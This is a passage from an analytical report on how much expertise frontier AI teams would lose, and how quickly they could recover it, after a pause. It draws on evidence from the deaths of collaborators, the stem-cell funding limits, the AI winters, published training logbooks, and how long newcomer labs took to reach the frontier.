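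The coauthors' publication rate, adjusted for the quality of their papers, fell permanently. MIT News reports that current collaborations did not suffer and that the decline appeared only several years after the death, so temporary disruption while a team looked for a substitute does not fully explain it. The decline was also sharper for coauthors whose topics overlapped more with the star's, which suggests that they lost the star's ideas as well as the star's labor.

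Jaravel and his co-authors asked whether the same is true of ordinary inventors. They linked American patents to tax records, found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger, and matched each with a living inventor born in the same year who had applied for the same number of patents. They then compared about 14,000 co-inventors of those who died with about 13,000 co-inventors of the living matches. The two groups had followed similar paths before the deaths. Eight years afterwards, the co-inventors of those who died were earning about $7,000 a year less than they otherwise would have, or 4 per cent of average earnings.

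The table gives the effect on output. The results for Waldinger's earlier study and Oettl's study of star immunologists are those Jaravel and colleagues report. The studies measure output differently, but most count papers or patents and give more weight to better or more cited ones.

| Who was lost | Whose output fell | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| A star academic who died unexpectedly | Coauthors | 5 to 8% |
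| A star immunologist who died | Coauthors | 16% |
| An average coauthor dismissed by the Nazis | Physicists | 13% |
| An average coauthor dismissed by the Nazis | Chemists | 16.5% |
| An inventor who died at 60 or younger | Co-inventors | 15% after eight years |

These are moderate losses for people who kept their jobs, and they are fairly similar across different times and fields. But each comes from losing one collaborator, while a long pause could separate a researcher from all of their collaborators. The inventor study excluded the few people connected to more than one death, so it cannot show whether the effects of several deaths simply add up or whether a team collapses after a certain number.

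Several other comparisons suggest that the inventors lost something specific to the partnership. Inventors at the same employer who had never shared a patent with the dead person did not suffer, and their patents even increased slightly, perhaps because a death freed up promotions and resources. People who had worked with the dead person's collaborators, but never with the dead person, were also unaffected. The fall was larger where two inventors had worked together a lot, and much smaller when the researchers excluded the pair's joint patents.

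Jaravel and colleagues call what was lost team-specific capital, meaning skills and knowledge that are useful only with particular collaborators. Their evidence fitted better with partners learning to work together over several projects than with some pairs being a good match from the start. If so, a newly assembled AI team would need time to reach its full ability even if every member was excellent.

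Unlike collaborators separated by death, two engineers who worked together at an AI company and left at the start of a pause could both return five years later. The evidence does not show whether they would quickly recover their old way of working or have to learn it again.

The losses also took time to show. Jaravel and colleagues explain this by modeling invention as a random process whose success rate drops immediately when a collaborator dies. Patents and earnings decline more slowly because an inventor usually needs more than a year to turn an idea into a patent application, and earlier joint work keeps bringing in income for a while. Consistent with this, they found that the decline was gradual mainly in technologies where patents take a long time. A restarted AI team might similarly look healthy for a year or two while it finished ideas from before the pause.

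### Keeping teams together

Corporate bankruptcies are closer to the break-up of a whole organisation. *Teams and Bankruptcy*, by Baghai, Silva and Ye, followed American inventors whose employers had gone bankrupt. Inventors who had depended on teams produced fewer and lower-impact patents afterwards. However, past collaborators were likely to move to the same new firm, and team inventors who moved together became more productive.

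The last result may partly reflect selection, because a new employer is more likely to hire a whole team if the team is good. But the result still suggests that some of the damage is avoidable. If AI companies had to shut down frontier work, robotics firms or laboratories doing permitted research could hire whole groups, which would preserve more expertise than if each engineer found a job alone.

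The evidence from inventors complicates RAND's advice to keep a small number of submarine designers in every speciality. A company could follow that advice by choosing the best person from each of thirty teams, and end up with a group whose members had never worked together. The evidence favours choosing people from different specialities who have already completed projects together, even if a few of them are not the best in their field.

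### When a star's death opens a field

Losing a scientist can harm collaborators without harming the whole field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They used the subject matter of papers to identify the small subfields each scientist had worked in, then compared these with similar subfields whose eminent scientists had survived.

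After a star died, former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers before the death, so the increase from everyone else was enough to offset their decline. It had fully done so by five years after the death. Total output rose by about 5 per cent, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

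The new papers came largely from scientists in other fields rather than the star's existing competitors. They drew on different earlier research, and a disproportionate number became highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. It seems more likely that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge an exceptionally accomplished scientist in the star's own field. Fewer newcomers arrived where the star's collaborators were close-knit or were in a position to limit access to funding and publication.

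Experienced researchers have habits and loyalties as well as know-how. If some leading AI researchers did not return after a pause, newcomers might try approaches that those leaders would have discouraged. Losing the leaders could then lengthen reproduction time, because fewer people would know how to rebuild the old model, but it could lengthen recovery time less, or even shorten it.

These findings may not apply to frontier AI. The three economists warn against applying them to fields with a different structure, such as high-energy physics, where expensive equipment concentrates work in a few large teams. Frontier AI resembles high-energy physics more than it resembles most biomedical research. A newcomer to a biomedical subfield can start with a modest laboratory, but a newcomer to frontier AI would need enormous computing power, which the existing companies might still control. The scientists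 who took over from the stars who died had also been working in neighbouring fields all along. A pause might leave few people with suitable recent experience, depending on how much neighbouring research it allowed.

### Soviet weapons scientists after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed, some of its nuclear weapons scientists lost their jobs, and the American government feared that they would sell their skills to states that wanted a bomb. Carrigan describes the projects the government set up to prevent this, which were part of a wider effort called Cooperative Threat Reduction. They included grants for some senior weapons scientists to continue working in Russia, and efforts to open the closed nuclear cities and build partnerships with Western companies.

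After 15 years, government reports and academic studies both found that the effort to move these scientists into peaceful work had progressed slowly. Yet the mass departure to hostile states never happened. Many former Soviet scientists did emigrate, but to the West.

It is hard to know how much the grants contributed, because no similar group of weapons scientists went without them. Carrigan's alternative explanation is that states building nuclear weapons rarely recruit foreigners for important work, and instead send their own scientists abroad to learn and then bring them home. By 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites, while foreign governments were mainly watching for Russians trying to leave. An AI treaty that tracked only the movements of former frontier researchers could have the same gap, since they might pass on a good deal of know-how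 to visitors without changing jobs.

The projects also differed from a cadre in their aim, which was to keep scientists away from weapons work elsewhere. A physicist who spent ten years on a civilian project would count as a success even if he could no longer design a warhead. Governments might pay former AI researchers to work on medical software for the same reason. That could keep them from joining a secret project, but their skill in training frontier models could still fade.

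### American limits on stem cell research

Governments have sometimes restricted a line of research while the scientists stayed in their posts, which resembles an AI pause more closely than a death or dismissal does. One of the best-studied cases is research on human embryonic stem cells, which come from early embryos and can develop into many kinds of tissue. The first major paper on them appeared in November 1998. On 9 August 2001 the American government announced that it would not fund research on cells extracted after that date, because extracting them involves destroying embryos. The rule lasted until March 2009.

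It was much weaker than a ban. Scientists could still use private or state money, and federal funds were available for work on some cells that researchers had already extracted. This was the first federal funding for research of this kind, but the previous administration had led scientists to expect more generous terms.

Researchers who used private money still had to raise it and set up a separate laboratory with new staff, equipment and supplies, according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego, who studied how these cells become brain cells, said he was limiting his effort in the field because of the time and resources this took.

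*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated the rule's effect on American research by counting how many later papers by American and foreign scientists cited 16 important papers on embryonic stem cells. It did the same for RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that was also an American breakthrough of 1998 but was not subject to the rule. Comparing the American share of the citing papers in the two fields before and after 2001 separated the rule's effect from general trends, such as the growth of science in other countries.

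American output was 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level after the rule, but most of this shortfall occurred between 2001 and 2003, and output recovered between 2004 and 2007. Scientists at elite universities made up nearly all the lost ground, and papers written with foreign partners were less affected than purely American ones. Furman and colleagues concluded from their interviews that researchers at elite universities had found other sources of money.

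Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall effect when they compared countries' shares of 1,847 publications on embryonic stem cells with their shares in related fields. Between 1999 and 2010, Americans contributed to 34 per cent of the papers on embryonic stem cells, 29 per cent of those on other stem cells and 34 per cent of those on RNA interference.

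Both studies found an early lag followed by a recovery, so they disagree less than their headlines suggest. The field produced only 42 papers in its first five years, according to Vakili and his co-authors, so a large percentage shortfall at that stage would barely affect the decade's total. A short interruption early in a field may be less serious than one in a mature industry because there are fewer skills to lose, though the country can also lose an early lead.

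State governments helped later, providing $250 million in 2007 alone, and research became concentrated in states such as California and Massachusetts. But the first states began funding the work only in 2005 and 2006, and publication trends in funded and unfunded states did not diverge until about 2007. State money therefore cannot explain the start of the recovery, which Furman and colleagues date to 2004. Private money and foreign partners are more likely explanations. Almost 30 per cent of American papers on embryonic stem cells had a foreign coauthor, and Americans worked especially often with scientists in countries that had few restrictions.

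Neither study followed individual scientists to see who left the field. Many laboratories already used several kinds of stem cell, so researchers could move to adult or animal cells. Furman and colleagues thought this so likely that they chose not to use research on those cells as their main comparison group. Such moves would have kept researchers in practice at some of the same techniques, much as smaller training runs would if large ones were capped.

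The rule had a more visible effect on the work it targeted, which was making new cell lines (populations of cells that laboratories keep growing from one original source). Vakili and colleagues cite a study by Moon and Cho, who found that this kind of research by Americans fell by about 6 per cent relative to their other work on embryonic stem cells. Research on making new lines accounted for less than a tenth of publications in the field, so the decline didn't show up in the overall totals. The effect of a cap on large AI training runs could similarly be missed in publication counts.

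The studies say little about the speed of a restart, mainly because American output recovered while the rule was still in force. They measure how well scientists worked around a restriction, not how quickly they resumed after one ended. Furman and colleagues expect such workarounds where a topic is exciting, other funding is available and scientists disagree with the reasons for the policy. Frontier AI would probably meet the first two conditions, and at least some researchers would disagree with the reasons for a pause. But other funding would not help if a law prohibited the work itself.

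Countries with tighter limits give some idea of what stronger rules do. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries, including Germany, Japan, France and Italy, as constrained, which typically meant that they banned research on embryonic stem cells but allowed work on other stem cells. Between 1999 and 2010, these countries together produced 28 per cent of papers on other stem cells but only 11 per cent of those on embryonic ones, about 60 per cent less than their usual share. Some of this gap may reflect cultural objections that would have discouraged the research even without a law. But the gap is much larger than any effect of the American funding rule, and it arose even though scientists in those countries could still read the literature and collaborate with laboratories abroad.

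Countries without such limits gained the share that the constrained ones lost. Vakili and colleagues quote another researcher, whose interviewees in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance gave them a chance to make their mark. If only one country paused frontier AI, its researchers might likewise find partners abroad, and other countries would preserve the skills. The country could learn from them after the pause, as the British submarine yard learned from Electric Boat.

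Under an effective worldwide pause, no foreign laboratory could legally keep practising, so a restart would depend on records, former researchers and whatever related work the rules had permitted. The studies of single countries and teams therefore probably understate how much know-how would be lost, but they may overstate the damage to careers and competitiveness, because no rival would have moved ahead in the meantime.

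## Who left and who stayed in the AI winters

AI research has already shrunk several times without any law requiring it. In these AI winters, funders and many researchers lost interest in the field, or in one approach to it, and the remaining researchers had to decide whether to carry on. The winters are the only episodes in which the skills at risk were in AI. They are hard to measure because the people who carried on wrote much of the history, which includes little about those who left.

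### Britain from the Lighthill report to Alvey

In September 1971 Brian Flowers wrote to the mathematician James Lighthill about a review of AI research. Flowers chaired the Science Research Council, the main public funder of British university science. Lighthill held a famous chair at Cambridge but had never worked in AI. He spent 39 days on the review and submitted it in 1972. The council published it the following year with comments from four other scientists.

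Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He saw value in advanced automation, such as factory machinery, and in using computers to study the nervous system. He saw little value in the work meant to connect the two, much of which aimed at building robots. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he approved of AI as a tool for other sciences but dismissed "pure" AI research. He expected real benefits to take at least 25 years, according to Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018).

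The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) is a convenient date for the start of the British AI winter, but it may not have been the main cause, despite the usual account. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) shows that the council steered Lighthill towards certain conclusions before he began, although the report appeared to be independent. If the council already had doubts, it might have cut AI funding without his help. Agar also argues that Lighthill was applying a principle he had held throughout his career, that the best research is tightly coupled to practical problems. A later preface to the report describes a loss of confidence lasting almost a decade and dates the next major effort to September 1982.

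Some of the departures also had local causes. Two leading figures, Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, left Edinburgh, the centre of British AI. In a 1982 letter cited by Agar, Lighthill blamed difficulties within the university. Gregory, at least, cannot have left because of the report, since he was already listed as being in Bristol when people were being chosen to consult for the review. Donald Michie, Edinburgh's best-known AI researcher, stayed but, in Lighthill's words, "moved to the sidelines", and took early retirement in 1982. Lighthill claimed that the reorganisation after his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, but he had an interest in saying so, and Michie was still complaining in the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty.

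The best evidence of how many people remained comes from Erik Arnold, a consultant who evaluated the AI part of the programme that later revived the field. According to a summary of his evaluation in *Contemporary Cybernetics* (1989), Britain had very few scientists and "probably only one university department" capable of the work when Japan announced its plans for advanced computers in the early 1980s.

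British AI had been small to begin with. When AI groups from three countries met on Loch Tay in Scotland around the time of Lighthill's review, both British groups came from Edinburgh. Agar also quotes a complaint about the teaching at "the one postgraduate course", which was at Edinburgh too. Britain had only one capable department ten years later partly because it had never had many. This concentration also meant that one university's internal quarrels could seriously damage the whole country's supply of AI researchers.

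### Where the British researchers went

Flowers, by then a member of the House of Lords, described the shortage himself in January 1984. According to Hansard (1984), the record of debates in Parliament, he said that industry had offered few jobs in software and electronic engineering for some years. Many of the best graduates had gone abroad, especially to the United States, and the universities had been shrinking, and "now there is a shortage." He was speaking of computing and electronics in general, so his remarks do not show how many AI researchers emigrated, or how many left because of Lighthill.

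Geoffrey Hinton, who took his doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1970s, did leave Britain. He made his career in the United States and Canada, where he became a leading advocate of neural networks, so his skills stayed in the field even though Britain lost them. The United States had several AI groups, and in May 1973 eleven researchers from four American institutions wrote jointly to Flowers. British researchers who wanted to stay in AI could look for posts in those groups.

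### What the remnant did for the revival

Researchers who stayed in Britain could still seek money for automation or for studies of the mind, because Lighthill had condemned only part of the field. They also benefited from neighbouring subjects, which continued to do well. Flowers told the Lords that some strong university groups had put Britain ahead of Japan, for the time being, in declarative languages, in which a programmer describes the desired result instead of listing the steps.

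By 1981 a group of leading AI academics was ready to rehabilitate the subject, which they called "intelligent knowledge-based systems" to avoid association with the Lighthill report. Japan's plans later persuaded the government to fund the work. A committee under John Alvey proposed a national computing programme in 1982, and ministers announced their response on 28 April 1983 (Hansard, 1983). The programme covered four technologies, including AI, and was to cost about £350 million, of which the government would pay about £200 million. By November Edinburgh's AI department was working with the electronics company GEC on a system to turn designs into finished products with as little human help as possible.

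Staff were harder to find than funding. *Information Technology skills shortage* describes the Alvey committee's alarm that it could not see who would do the extra work. In response, the government decided to create 70 university posts in information technology for 1983–84 and 1,000 additional postgraduate studentships, mainly for graduates in other subjects (Hansard, 1983). Universities had filled most of the first posts by January 1984. The researchers who had stayed in the field therefore supplied the plan and some of the teachers, but most of the extra staff would have to be newcomers.

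Flowers thought that Britain should educate and employ at least twice as many graduates over the next five years if Alvey was to produce results within a decade. A workforce that doubles every five years grows by about 15 per cent a year. At that rate, a field that had shrunk from 1,000 researchers to 200 would take nearly 12 years to recover, compared with less than five at 40 per cent a year. His target covered computing as a whole, and a small field can grow faster by recruiting from larger ones, but it gives some idea of what growth an informed observer considered ambitious.

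Arnold judged that the programme had strengthened the cadre of academic AI researchers and had begun to build skills in British industry. *Contemporary Cybernetics* reported his judgement in 1989, so the revival was visible within about six years of the government's announcement. Showing that activity had also returned to its 1973 level would require counts of researchers in both years.

### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

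The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, an early neural network, in the 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights after mistakes. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proved that such single-layer networks cannot solve certain simple problems.

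A standard example is to answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold *θ*. The network must satisfy four conditions:

- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer is "no", so 0 ≤ *θ*.
- With only the first input on, the answer is "yes", so *w*₁ > *θ*.
- With only the second input on, the answer is "yes", so *w*₂ > *θ*.
- With both inputs on, the answer is "no", so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ*.

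The two middle conditions make *w*₁ + *w*₂ greater than 2*θ*, which is at least *θ*, and this contradicts the last condition. A network with an extra layer between input and output can solve the problem, but researchers in 1969 had no good general method for training one. Preserving old skills could not have supplied this knowledge, because the field had not yet discovered it.

Later accounts often treated the book *Perceptrons* as proof that researchers had to abandon neural networks. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that this interpretation took hold because proponents of symbolic AI, the rival approach based on explicit symbols and rules, gained control of money and authority. Olazaran maintains that researchers in the area could reasonably read the results in different ways at the time.

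*A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) describes what happened to three American groups. Rosenblatt himself died in 1971. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford turned to adaptive filters, which adjust themselves to remove noise from a signal. The group at the Stanford Research Institute moved into robotics and symbolic AI. Two of its members, Charles Rosen and Nils Nilsson, had worked on trainable networks in the early 1960s. By 1973 both were writing to Flowers in the controversy over Lighthill's report, defending the kind of AI that had displaced trainable networks.

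Most of these researchers stayed in science but changed topics, and they took some of their know-how with them. Widrow's filters learned by a rule closely related to the one that later trained multilayer networks. Other engineers had less reason to come back. According to the pattern-recognition blog 37steps, the field already had good alternatives for classifying data, and engineers were glad of an excuse to avoid perceptrons.

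A few researchers continued to study neural networks, including Stephen Grossberg in Boston, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Shun-ichi Amari in Tokyo. Much of their work was mathematical and needed little equipment, so a university post was enough to support it.

The revival came in the late 1980s, after David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 how well backpropagation could train networks with more than one layer. Rumelhart was a psychologist who had not belonged to any of the three groups. The revival drew on ideas that the remaining researchers had kept in circulation, but nobody had to rebuild the old machines. Rosenblatt's machine had stored its weights in electrical components turned by motors, while the new networks ran as programs on ordinary computers.

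### The second lull and the victory of 2012

Neural networks lost favour again in the 1990s. Hinton in Toronto, Yann LeCun in New York and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal were among those who kept working on them, and a Canadian research institute paid for a small research network that brought them and others together. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students used a neural network to win a well-known image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

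The few researchers who stayed mattered a great deal in this case. The winning team was a researcher who had worked on networks since the 1970s and two people he had taught during the lull. Three professors with students can preserve a skill better than a larger number of experts with nobody to teach, which supports adding new recruits to any group of experts kept on through a pause. But the three professors stand out partly because their methods eventually worked. Other small groups presumably kept using methods that never did, and few people study how well those groups preserved their know-how.

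The specialists who had remained in the mainstream lost more than those who had worked on its edge. *Neurons Spike Back* draws on interviews with French computer scientists who took part in the revival. One describes leading computer vision researchers trying to explain why the new method could not work, then realising that "ten years of intelligence, fine-tuning, and sophistication" had been more or less thrown out. Although these experts had practised continuously, with funding and good colleagues, much of their know-how lost its value almost at once. The interviewee was on the winning side and may exaggerate the loss, since skills such as preparing image data and testing results remained useful.

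### Expert systems

An expert system applies rules, often hundreds, that its builders collected by interviewing specialists. Companies invested heavily in these systems in the 1980s, and some bought Lisp machines, computers designed to run Lisp, then the main programming language of AI. The boom then faded. *Comments on Martin Lam's article* cites a Wall Street Journal headline from July 1990 about slow growth and "Big Cutbacks" in the American AI industry.

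A headline shows the direction of the change but not its size. Even conference attendance, a common measure of such slumps, would include salespeople and curious managers as well as researchers, so a fall could mean that many experts had left or that fewer companies were looking to buy.

The skills mostly went out of use. Ordinary computers became fast enough to replace Lisp machines, and later AI methods learned from data much of what engineers had once learned by interviewing specialists. Some of what the engineers knew about logic, databases and programming was still useful in other jobs. Nobody needed to restore the old industry, so its loss of staff is little evidence of how long restoring it would have taken.

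### Measuring the restarts

The dates allow only rough comparisons, and the last column matters more than the number of years.

| Episode | Setback | Renewed interest or funding | Years between | First clear advance on earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British AI | 1973 | 1983 | 10 | No single result marks it |
| Neural networks after *Perceptrons* | 1969 | Late 1980s | Nearly 20 | 1986, at the start of the revival |
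| Neural networks in the second lull | 1990s | 2012 | Between 10 and 20 | 2012, at the start of the revival |
| Expert systems | About 1990 | No revival in the old form | None | None |

In both neural-network revivals, success came first and attracted money and people. The delay between revival and results better than the old ones was therefore close to zero, but it can't be used to estimate how quickly a depleted team can catch up, because the revivals would not have happened without the results. After a pause, work would resume when a government or treaty allowed it, whether or not anybody had made a discovery. Only the British case is similar, because the decision to spend money came before the search for people.

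Acceptance also spread unevenly, reaching pattern recognition several years later than psychology. According to 37steps, multilayer networks took almost 25 years to return to pattern recognition, and people who presented work on them in the meantime faced critical questions.

### How far a winter resembles a pause

Researchers left during the AI winters because they or their funders thought the work was failing. They had little reason to regret losing skills that seemed to lead nowhere, and they were largely right about expert systems. A pause would instead halt work on methods that succeed, and a ban on research would prevent newer methods from replacing them. A restart would therefore probably depend more on old skills than the winters suggest.

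The law would also restrict the ways people kept those skills alive. British researchers could rename their subject and move towards work that funders liked, and Widrow could use a similar learning rule in a different product. A treaty like MIRI's draft would leave room for some of this, but inspectors would have good reason to suspect any project that closely resembled frontier training. A strict pause is most likely to forbid the activities that preserve the most know-how.

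Equipment is another difference. Grossberg and Amari needed little more than a salary, and even the winning network of 2012 ran on two graphics processors sold for computer games. Researchers who stayed in the field during a modern pause could study theory and small models just as cheaply, but not very large training runs. Computers improved throughout the winters, which helped those who had kept working on methods that needed more computing power.

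A pause would also retain different people than a winter does. Researchers who stay through a winter believe in an unpopular idea strongly enough to risk their careers, and some of them spend those years working out what was wrong with it. During a pause, the people who stayed would be those with permission to work, probably in safety research or in a group chosen by a company or government. They might preserve existing methods more faithfully than the believers did, but be less likely to come up with a replacement.

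Demand for researchers would probably be much stronger at the end of a pause than it was at the end of the AI winter. British industry had very little interest in AI when Japan's announcement revived the subject, and the government had to coax companies into joining the Alvey programme. The committee had wanted the state to fund 90 per cent of some projects, but ministers limited its share of industrial work to 50 per cent because they wanted a firmer commitment from companies. After a pause on a profitable technology, companies would compete for former researchers and could offer enough to bring many of them back from other careers. But high pay would not make up for the researchers who were never trained, and rival offers could split up teams that had stayed together throughout the pause.

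## How much frontier AI know-how is unwritten and how fast newcomers acquire it

The AI winters ended before anyone had trained a large language model, so they give little idea of how much of today's know-how is unwritten. Published records of training runs show what people can write down, and the time newcomers have needed to approach the frontier gives a rough idea of how long the rest takes to learn.

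### What stays behind

An AI company that laid off its training teams would still have the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the code, the training data, the logs of past runs and its internal papers. A few engineers could use the weights to keep the old model running without knowing how it was trained. The code would be harder to take over. Hugging Face counts 269,000 lines in Megatron-LM, a framework used to train several large models, and considers it hard for beginners.

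The company could lose its sense of which experiments to run. The effects of changes to a training setup do not simply add up, and no team can test every combination. Sensible ideas also often fail. Hugging Face gives the example of scientific papers, which look like excellent training data but can make small models worse because the writing is so specialised. A good archive would record how this and every other past experiment turned out, but it would be less help to a new team choosing among untried ideas.

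Coordination is another skill that files preserve poorly. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, listed 197 authors on its V3 model paper. It classed 148 of them as research and engineering staff, while most of the others annotated data or handled business and compliance (Zegart and Johnston, 2025, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*). A successor could read the list of roles but would still have to work out how these people shared information and who had the authority to stop a training run.

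### What a training log records

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at Meta trained a 175-billion-parameter model to roughly match GPT-3, which OpenAI had published two years earlier. Meta also released its development notes and full logbook (Meta AI, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*), which makes this one of the fullest public records of a large training run.

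According to the web page *OPT-175B*, the 114-page logbook follows the engineers who took turns on call. The run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, but training was under way for only 52 to 59 per cent of that time, depending on how one counts the days.

Hardware caused much of the trouble. Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts in two months and estimate more than 70 automatic ones. The procedure for a manual restart was one a newcomer could follow from a checklist: pause the run, test the machines to find the faulty ones, remove those and resume from the last checkpoint.

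Sudden divergences in the loss took more judgement to fix. The engineers usually reduced the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, and went back to an earlier checkpoint. They chose the checkpoint by watching the size of the values in the model's final layer and a multiplier that keeps very small numbers from being rounded to zero, which tended to collapse when the loss diverged. They looked for a point where the multiplier was still at least 1.0 and after which the final-layer values would shrink instead of growing without limit. They also tried a simpler optimizer, but progress stalled and they switched back. Resetting the multiplier sometimes got the run working again, but not always.

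A restarting team with this log could avoid repeating the failed attempts it records. But the log covers only one run. Zhang and colleagues found their two warning signs by noticing that several things went wrong together, and engineers working with a different model would have to find the signs specific to that model. One of the two signs, the multiplier, has also become less useful, because it compensates for a number format with a narrow range and most later teams use a format that does not need it.

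Few developers have followed Meta's example. Complete logbooks have rarely been published, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of models with up to 40 billion parameters. Hardware caused most of the interruptions in that project too, because preliminary tests had already exposed the software bugs. Someone had to resubmit the job by hand after each failure, although the scheduling software could have done this automatically. The K2 Team's restart program handled loss spikes as well. These projects suggest that developers are gradually automating the routine work of keeping a training run going, with code that would survive a pause, and leaving engineers to handle the unusual cases.

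### Playbooks and open recipes

Hugging Face's playbook explains the decisions behind SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens. It also covers mistakes. The team restarted the main run after 1 trillion tokens, for example. Later, a version of the model did well enough on the team's tests but ignored requests to talk like a pirate. The team traced this to code that had deleted every instruction of that kind from the training data. No test had caught the error, and the team found it only because its members regularly chatted with unfinished models.

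The playbook recommends the habit, but it is harder to write down which odd replies are worth investigating. Lewis Tunstall, who helped write the playbook, says in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that matter never reach the final paper.

Some developers now publish nearly everything about how they train their models. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* gives the model's architecture, the exact mixture of data at each stage and the training method. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, praise Apertus, a Swiss language model, because its builders opened the data and the development process as well as the code and weights. A competent outsider should be able to repeat the training from such documentation without meeting the developers.

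However, the most open runs are much smaller than frontier ones. Training SmolLM3 took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The research organisation Epoch AI gives a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5, more than 300 times as much. A recipe developed at the smaller scale may not cover problems that appear at the larger one. Hugging Face also says teams learn training by doing it, and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. If that is right, even an excellent playbook would only partly make up for several years without practice.

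Newcomers can also copy a good design without understanding it. Hugging Face advises them to start from a model that already works. Alibaba's Qwen team started from Meta's Llama, and Moonshot, another Chinese company, started from DeepSeek-V3 for its Kimi K2. Newcomers who do this inherit solutions to problems they have never seen, as some builders of the TEA laser did when they copied its short leads. A restarting team could do the same with its own last model. It would run more risk once it began to change the design, because it might not know which features it could safely remove.

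### How long newcomers took

DeepSeek, xAI and Meta's rebuilt AI lab each built models close to the best within about two years. The scores below come from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number.

| Newcomer | Start | Model | Time taken | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2023 | R1, January 2025 | About two years at most | Passed several benchmark levels 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview |
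| xAI | 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 | About two years | Scored 147.4, level with OpenAI's o3 (147.3), released in April 2025 |
| Meta's rebuilt laboratory | Mid-2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | About nine months | Scored 155.1, a level that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3) had reached two months earlier |

The scores have margins of error of several points, so the table shows that these companies came close to the frontier, but not who was ahead. They may have come close with earlier models, in which case the times are overestimates.

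Elon Musk launched xAI with researchers from companies including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who brought much of its initial know-how. Meta also acquired know-how by hiring, and paid more for it. Schneier and Sanders cite a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years. Meta had already trained OPT and several generations of Llama, and its data centres, code and records were still there when the new leaders arrived. In that respect, Meta's nine months resemble a restart after a pause, except that the people it hired had been training frontier models until they changed jobs.

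DeepSeek is the most interesting of the three because far fewer of its researchers seem to have learned from the American leaders in person. Zegart and Johnston traced the careers of 201 researchers credited on its first five papers. More than half (111) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Only 49 had ever had an American affiliation, and 31 of those had spent a single year in the United States. These researchers evidently got a long way using published papers and their own experiments, which undermines any strong claim that frontier know-how passes only through personal contact.

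Zegart and Johnston argue that DeepSeek's researchers were experienced, contrary to the popular view. They compared DeepSeek's authors with the 265 listed on OpenAI's o1 report. The median DeepSeek author had an h-index of 7 (seven papers cited at least seven times each), against 6 at OpenAI, but the median OpenAI author had more citations, 338 against 249. These numbers measure academic success, and a widely cited researcher may never have rescued a failing training run.

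The career histories have a similar gap because they come from publication records. If a researcher spent two years at an AI company and published nothing there, the job might not appear. AI researchers who move from universities to industry publish about 65 per cent fewer papers afterwards, according to *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026). DeepSeek's staff may therefore have had more industry experience than the data show.

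DeepSeek also had a lot of practice of its own. It published its five papers in just over a year, and 31 people contributed to all of them. Its $6 million figure for training V3 covered only the final run, while outside experts put the true computing cost closer to half a billion dollars. That estimate is uncertain, but the gap suggests how much the company spent on other work. A team copying the final method could skip most of the failed experiments, but it would also miss what DeepSeek's staff learned from them.

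### The lag of open models

Another measure is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months; its earlier estimate was three. Both are averages for whichever open model was best at the time, and individual models can lag further. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 146.5 in December 2025, nearly eight months after o3 had passed that level.

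Other methods give longer lags. *How far behind are open models* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. It sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each threshold. The lag is four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers of open models may have trained on the public questions or very similar ones, which would make their models look better than they are. But testers often run open models through outside providers, and faults in those services could exaggerate the private lag.

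The lag also varies by task and over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and at about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, Meta's Llama-3-405B took more than a year to match GPT-4, far longer than R1 took to follow o1-preview. On the 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around R1's release and has grown since.

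These figures measure how far developers of open models were behind their closed competitors, not how long a new team would need to learn the work. The open developers had practised teams and were already preparing their next model when a competing closed model appeared. The lag shows that being first protects a company for only a few months while everyone is working. A team that stopped for five years would have to rebuild its basic ability to do the work, and the two years that DeepSeek and xAI needed are a better starting point for estimating how long that would take.

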